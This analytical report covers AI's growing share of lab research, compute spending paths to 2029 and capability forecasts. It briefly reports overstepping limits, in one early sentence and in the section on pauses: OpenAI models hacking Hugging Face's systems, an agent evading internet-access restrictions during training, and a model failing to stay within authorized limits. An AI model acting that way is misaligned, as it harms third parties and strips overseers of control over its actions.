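Anthropic and OpenAI have begun publishing measures of how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic divides its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weights them by the staff time they take, and rates each on Epoch AI's automation scale. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's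 progress toward automating research, and in September OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern".

| Measure | Latest figure | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's work that Claude "leads" | 26% | AI does most of a task from a general instruction, and a person supervises |
| Anthropic's work where Claude at least "collaborates" | Over 90% | AI does large parts of a task, often under close human direction |
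| Anthropic's fully autonomous work | None | AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without a person |
| Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | Over 80% | Share of code, whatever its importance |
| OpenAI's research intern | Announced in September 2026 | AI does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction |

These figures measure how much work the labs give to AI, not how much faster their research goes. OpenAI also reported a figure of 3.1 workdays, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

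Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's index, because the company used its own models to make the ratings and hasn't published them task by task. The rise from almost nothing to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as a rating error, but the exact percentage means little.

Writing code faster also moves the delay to another stage. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic. The lines of code merged per engineer each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If coding took half of an engineer's time and became eight times as fast, and the rest took as long as before, the engineer would finish projects 1.8 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/8)).

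Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the evidence on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey showed little about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR also criticized the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly finds that existing evidence is insufficient to forecast the automation of AI research.

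### From productivity to progress

Even researchers who agree on how much AI helps staff disagree about how much it speeds up overall progress. Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in staff productivity and estimated that doubling the pace of progress this way would take about ten times that, or roughly a 40-fold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both the fourfold gain and this conversion. Its author guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough, and thinks that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eight times.

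The table uses the CES formula to compare these claims. For each gain in labor, it gives the value of σ at which research effort would double, with equal weights and fixed computing power. The calculation assumes that progress rises in proportion to research effort.

| Source of the estimate | Gain in labor needed to double progress | Implied σ | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 times | About 0.5 | About 2 times |
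| AI Futures Project | 8 times | About 0.6 | About 3 times |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | About 0.75 | About 8 times |

All three imply that σ is below 1, so a fixed amount of computing power eventually limits progress. They differ on how far away that limit is. The calculation is rough, partly because the formula treats making each researcher faster the same as adding researchers who work in parallel, when extra speed is worth more.

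More direct evidence comes from METR's work inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, when it had access to internal data, staff and test scores for unreleased models. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. AI was mostly assisting researchers and couldn't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

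If that summary is accurate, Redwood's conversion looks more realistic than Anthropic's. Progress has roughly doubled, while staff are probably not even four times as productive, let alone 40 times. But this is one lab, and AI research should help most with well-specified tasks. The industry's best ECI score shows no similar doubling, and was still rising by about 15 points a year in September 2026.

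Faster progress in AI doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up the research. Epoch AI dates an acceleration in Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores to April 2024, when AI did very little of the labs' research.

A doubling at Anthropic would still be important, but it wouldn't mean that the process can sustain itself. In a survey METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. Those estimates predate the recent evidence and now look somewhat low. Even so, the pace seems more likely to double once and stay there for several years, while computing power keeps growing, than to accelerate without limit.

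Labs may also choose to go slower than they could. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

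### Chips, factories and buildings

AI could also increase computing capacity by improving chip designs, factory output or construction. The best-documented gains so far are in software that makes better use of existing chips. Whitfill and Wu note that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, reduced the time needed to train a language model by 1%. That is about equal to two weeks of the usual improvement in chips' cost-effectiveness.

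The physical stages have more room for improvement. As a hypothetical example, if AI helped engineers raise the share of processor dies that work from a typical 70% to 90%, the same wafers would yield 29% more usable dies. That would add as much output as several new fabs, but each fab could make this gain only once, and the extra dies would still need memory, which is scarce.

AI could also increase computing capacity by improving chip designs. If it doubled the annual improvement in price-performance from 30% to 60%, and spending grew by 70% a year, buyers would add 2.7 times as much computing power each year as the year before, instead of 2.2 times. A new design still has to go through manufacturing and testing before it reaches a data center, so better designs would probably affect capacity only toward the end of the decade.

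AI has less room to speed up permitting and construction, because planning is only part of the wait. It could prepare applications and help engineers study grid connections, but it couldn't shorten the wait for an electrical transformer or settle a political dispute like the one that halted approvals in Texas. Even if AI eliminated all the preparation for a new leading-edge fab, construction would still take about three years, so a fab approved at the end of 2026 would not open until about the end of 2029.

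## Three spending paths to 2029 and what each could deliver

At the end of 2029 the world could have anywhere from 185 million to 576 million H100e of AI computing power, depending mainly on what investors do after 2027. These are illustrative calculations, not published forecasts. They apply the growth formula from the first section to three spending paths:

- **Path A:** spending keeps growing by 70% a year.
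- **Path B:** spending follows the analysts' consensus for hyperscaler capex shown by Vanguard, an investment company. It rises 42% in 2027, from $777 billion to about $1.1 trillion, and then stays flat.
- **Path C:** spending matches Path B through 2027, halves in 2028 because investors lose patience, and stays there.

All three paths start with 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, including 13.3 million that chip companies sold that year. They assume that spending grows by 70% in 2026, each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, and no chips go out of service.

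| End of year | Path A (million H100e) | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2026 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2027 | 114 | 104 | 104 |
| 2028 | 258 | 174 | 139 |
| 2029 | 576 | 266 | 185 |

On Path C, where spending halves in 2028, the stock of computing power in 2029 would still be nine times as large as at the end of 2025. About half of that growth comes from purchases in 2026 and 2027, before the cut, and better chips make up for part of the cut. The world would therefore have only 30% less computing power than on Path B.

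Path A is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast. If spending grew 70% a year from Vanguard's 2025 figure of $416 billion, it would reach $3.5 trillion in 2029, or about 11% of today's US GDP, nearly twice the share that railroads reached at their peak. Electricity would also be a problem. If chips keep doing 40% more work per watt each year, the 2029 stock would need roughly 260 gigawatts on Path A, 150 on Path B and 120 on Path C, up from 30 at the end of 2025. CSIS counted just over 80 gigawatts of American data centers that could open by 2030.

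Path B may be too low, since analysts also underestimated spending in 2026. Vanguard's figures imply growth of 87% that year, but the calculation uses 70% because part of the increase paid for more expensive memory. Using 87% would raise all three 2029 totals by only about a tenth.

### How fast chips have to improve

The 30% improvement in price-performance is harder to defend. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while the formula gives 2.2-fold. If spending grew by 70% a year, each dollar must have bought 47% more computing power every year. Some of that is probably not real improvement, because companies have been putting a larger share of their capex into AI chips, which raises the figure even if the chips don't get better. That share can't keep rising indefinitely.

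Epoch AI also sees some evidence that growth is slowing, but the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which were not yet in the sales data.

| Yearly gain in price-performance | Path A (million H100e, end of 2029) | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 391 | 193 | 141 |
| 30% | 576 | 266 | 185 |
| 50% | 926 | 397 | 262 |

The 15% row represents a long shortage in which higher prices cancel half the usual gain. Path B with a 50% gain reaches nearly the same result as Path A with a 15% gain, so an error in this assumption could matter as much as the difference between spending $1.1 trillion and $3.5 trillion in 2029.

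Retirements matter much less. Chips sold by the end of 2025 would make up only 3% of the 2029 stock on Path A and 11% on Path C, so scrapping all of them would barely change the comparison.

### From computing power to capability

Suppose training compute grows twofold a year instead of fivefold, while algorithms still become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year instead of 15-fold. That sounds like a collapse, but capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute:

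ln 6 ÷ ln 15 = 0.66

AI would keep improving at about two-thirds of its former pace, or 10 ECI points a year instead of 15.

Growth in training compute doesn't have to slow as soon as growth in installed capacity does. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while it was running, which leaves room to grow. But if training compute grew fivefold a year while installed capacity grew 2.3-fold, then in less than five years a run of the same length would need all the installed capacity.

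Training runs for frontier models have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and longer runs account for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch expects runs to stop lengthening around 2027, when they reach nine months. Beyond that length, a lab usually does better to wait and start with newer chips and algorithms. Once runs stop lengthening, fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow to about 3.6-fold, even if nothing else changed.

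The next table takes a cautious case in which training compute grows only as fast as the world's stock in 2028 and 2029.

| 2028-2029 | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in the stock | 2.2 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| ECI points a year if algorithms still improve threefold | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| ECI points a year if algorithms slow down in proportion to compute | 8 | 4 | 3 |

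For Paths B and C, the assumption about algorithms matters more than the choice of path. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, halving the world's spending slows progress by only about one point a year. If algorithmic progress depends on ever more computing power, as experiments by Gundlach and colleagues partly suggest, even flat spending cuts progress by about 70%. Results could exceed both rows if AI does much of the research itself.

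The leading labs could also exceed the table's figures by continuing to take a larger share of the world's chips. Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. If the labs' share grew by a quarter each year, training compute on Path B would double annually, as in the first example.

More chips also let companies run more copies of the models they already have. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33-171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models. If memory then grew in line with the computing stock and each agent needed the same amount, the range for frontier models in 2029 would be about 170-860 million on Path A, 85-440 million on Path B and 60-300 million on Path C. These totals could be too low, because capacity for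 running agents grew 4.6-fold in a recent year while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### Task lengths under slower growth

METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to do it. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon for a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how this trend would change if computing power grew more slowly.

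Their model makes time horizon depend on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also take computing power, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Over time, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency becomes proportional to the growth rate of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute grow together, the result is simple:

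growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of time horizons, so a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

The researchers checked part of this using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Models within each family differ in training compute but use nearly the same algorithms. Models trained with ten times the compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long, and one slope fitted both families well. The evidence is thin, and the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

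The forecast bases future spending on OpenAI's projections, reported by The Information in 2025, which imply that growth in the company's computing power slows from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the trend suggests. An 80% success rate on those tasks would come seven years later than the trend suggests. Easier milestones are delayed less because AI reaches most of them before the slowdown. If larger models bring diminishing gains, the delays get much longer. A 50% success rate on week-long tasks would then come seven years late instead of two.

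These forecasts assume that only computing power limits algorithmic research. When Whitfill and colleagues also included human researchers, they found that halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assumed that staff would grow by about 60% a year. A lab that could add AI researchers much faster would see a smaller slowdown.

The forecasts for a 50% success rate already look too pessimistic. In May 2026 METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The UK's AI Security Institute and the AI Futures Project both estimate that horizons now double in a little over four months. A working month is about 170 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16. At the recent pace, AI would reach a one-month horizon in the second half of 2027, before computing growth slows on either Path B or Path C. This is only an extrapolation,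 and METR considers its current tests unreliable above 16 hours. Reaching the same horizon at an 80% success rate would take longer, and a slowdown in computing growth is more likely to delay it.

### Epoch AI's forecasts for 2030

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that the largest training run physically possible by the end of the decade would use about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, 10,000 times as many as OpenAI probably used for GPT-4. It estimated the limit set by each input separately.

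| Constraint | Available by 2030 | Largest possible run (calculations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1-5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several campuses | 2-45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20-400 million H100e | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the unavoidable delay as data move through a model. Each training step can start only after the previous one finishes, so adding chips can shorten a run only up to a point.

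Epoch's study was too cautious about power. Its central estimate for American AI data centers in 2030 was about 30 gigawatts, but all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 already needed that much, and many of them are in the United States. The shortages of 2026 were worst in memory, although Epoch had expected power to become the limit first, and power did delay many individual sites. Amazon's New Carlisle campus passed one gigawatt of computing equipment in November 2026, and at the recent ten-month doubling time the largest campus would reach five gigawatts in late 2028.

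The largest training run that Epoch AI has identified is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. That matches fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 to mid-2025. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would be 400 times larger. Training runs would reach that size in spring 2029 if they grew fivefold each year, but not until 2034 if they doubled each year.

There should be enough chips for such a run even if spending falls. By the study's conversion, it would need about 22 million H100e, which is more than the stock at the end of 2025 but only 4% of the 2029 stock on Path A, 8% on Path B and 12% on Path C. On Path C, a lab with OpenAI's present share of the world's chips would have to use nearly all its chips for one run. It might well decide not to, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5, since it could gain more from using them for experiments, reinforcement learning or serving customers.

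Epoch's 2025 report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, forecast that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025. It also forecast that the world's installed computing power would grow 2.3-fold a year and that the labs' revenue would triple each year. Both have grown faster so far. Installed computing power tripled in 2025, and Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of the same period a year earlier.

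The report's capability forecasts have also been cautious, partly because they were meant to predict the minimum that AI would be able to do. Its example of a task on which AI showed little sign of progress was proving a substantial new mathematical theorem without help. In August 2026, 6% of new mathematics preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution, according to Epoch AI. Two months later, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, The Next Web reported. Many had proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. Scaling trends didn't show when this progress would come, and the same uncertainty applies to tasks that AI still can't do.

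### A model that recommends $25 trillion

Even Path A involves far too little investment according to *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy. The model implies that the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of the world's output.

In the model, investment in chips, factories and research produces effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the world's work and supplies more "digital workers" for each task. That raises output, some of which is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner who knows how all this will turn out chooses the investments that give people the most consumption over time.

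The huge figure comes from the value of labor. Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* that people earn roughly $50 trillion a year worldwide. If AI could eventually do all that work, reaching that point even a year sooner would be worth an enormous sum, so the planner invests as much as possible early on.

Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, don't take its numbers literally, and they call its default forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. To see what would make the results more realistic, they first assumed that AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, but this barely changed the initial investment. They then added a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks. This lowered investment from 24% of world output to 15%, still many times the actual level. They suggest other explanations for the gap,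 such as future taxes, regulation, the cost of robots or an error in the model, but can't say which matters most. They still think the result is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

Ho also co-wrote the Epoch AI essay on lead times, which argues that the $25 trillion is doubtful mainly because investors can't know the returns in advance. The essay adds that *GATE* doesn't explicitly include the years it takes to build data centers and fabs. *GATE* does make rapid expansion more expensive, but in 2025 nobody could have bought 50 times as many AI chips at any price, so most of a $25 trillion budget would have gone to higher prices.

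Epoch AI says its *GATE* model still needs to be calibrated with real-world data. The model is useful for showing how much investment full automation could justify if it is achievable, but investors disagree about whether and when it will be.

### What forecasters assume about computing

The three paths barely differ before 2028, so forecasts for the next year or so don't depend much on which one investors choose. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* projects that, if the trend in time horizons holds, AI could do tasks that take a person weeks in 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, puts the doubling time for these horizons at 4-4.5 months. Extending either trend assumes that the growth in computing behind it continues, which is fairly safe through 2027 because companies have already bought or ordered much of the equipment.

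A later fall in spending would also have little effect on OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, because the date is so near. That goal is a company target, not an independent forecast.

Surveys give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist, defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed AGI would arrive before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community forecast in July was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a stricter definition.

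These forecasters don't share an assumption about computing power, so nobody can adjust their dates for a particular spending path. A date around 2050 implies that the current boom will end or slow long before AI reaches that standard, because spending can't grow by 70% a year for two decades. The philosopher Toby Ord also forecasts "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Much of the remaining gap between these forecasts and the labs' comes from differing definitions. For example, a model could complete month-long programming projects in 2027 and still fall far short of the best professionals in law, management or design.

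### Pauses and pacing

Labs can also choose not to train even when they have enough chips. In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, and the company paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported soon after that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

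These pauses were short. By mid-November, Epoch AI was testing a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. If half of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026 was for research and development, two weeks of that computing cost about $1 billion. The company could also use many of those chips for other work during the pauses.

A longer pause could set AI back more than a fall in investment. At 15 ECI points a year, stopping all progress for six months would set it back about seven points. By the earlier calculation, halving the world's spending in 2028 would set it back only two to four points by the end of 2029. A real pause would probably set it back less than seven points, because researchers could keep working on algorithms and data.

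In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more deliberate approach in which outside evaluators work inside the labs, companies coordinate the pace of development, and governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, but coordinating the pace is much harder. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump has said he won't slow AI down. The accord that six technology companies signed with him in September covers internal controls and outside auditors, and isn't legally binding.

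For now, the most likely pauses are therefore short ones by a single lab after an incident. They would delay particular models but do little to slow the growth of computing capacity, because suppliers would keep delivering the chips and data centers already ordered.

### Slow adoption

Customers' willingness to use AI limits the spending paths more directly, because their payments have to cover the equipment. At the yearly costs in the earlier revenue test, everything bought between 2026 and 2029 would cost about $1.6 trillion a year on Path A, $880 billion on Path B and $640 billion on Path C. Path B's $880 billion is nearly 2% of what the world pays for labor, which is a modest share if AI does a large part of office work, but it is far more than AI companies earn today.

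Large companies are adopting AI agents quickly, but the effect on their profits is less evident. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Among American businesses of all sizes, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

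Part of the delay comes from the work companies have to do around the AI, such as reviewing code, deciding what to build and finding people who want it. Research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described by MIT Sloan, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

The models aren't yet reliable enough for some jobs. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's real work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI scores. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A company that gets similar results may pay for AI as an assistant but won't yet pay as much for it as for an employee, however many chips are available.
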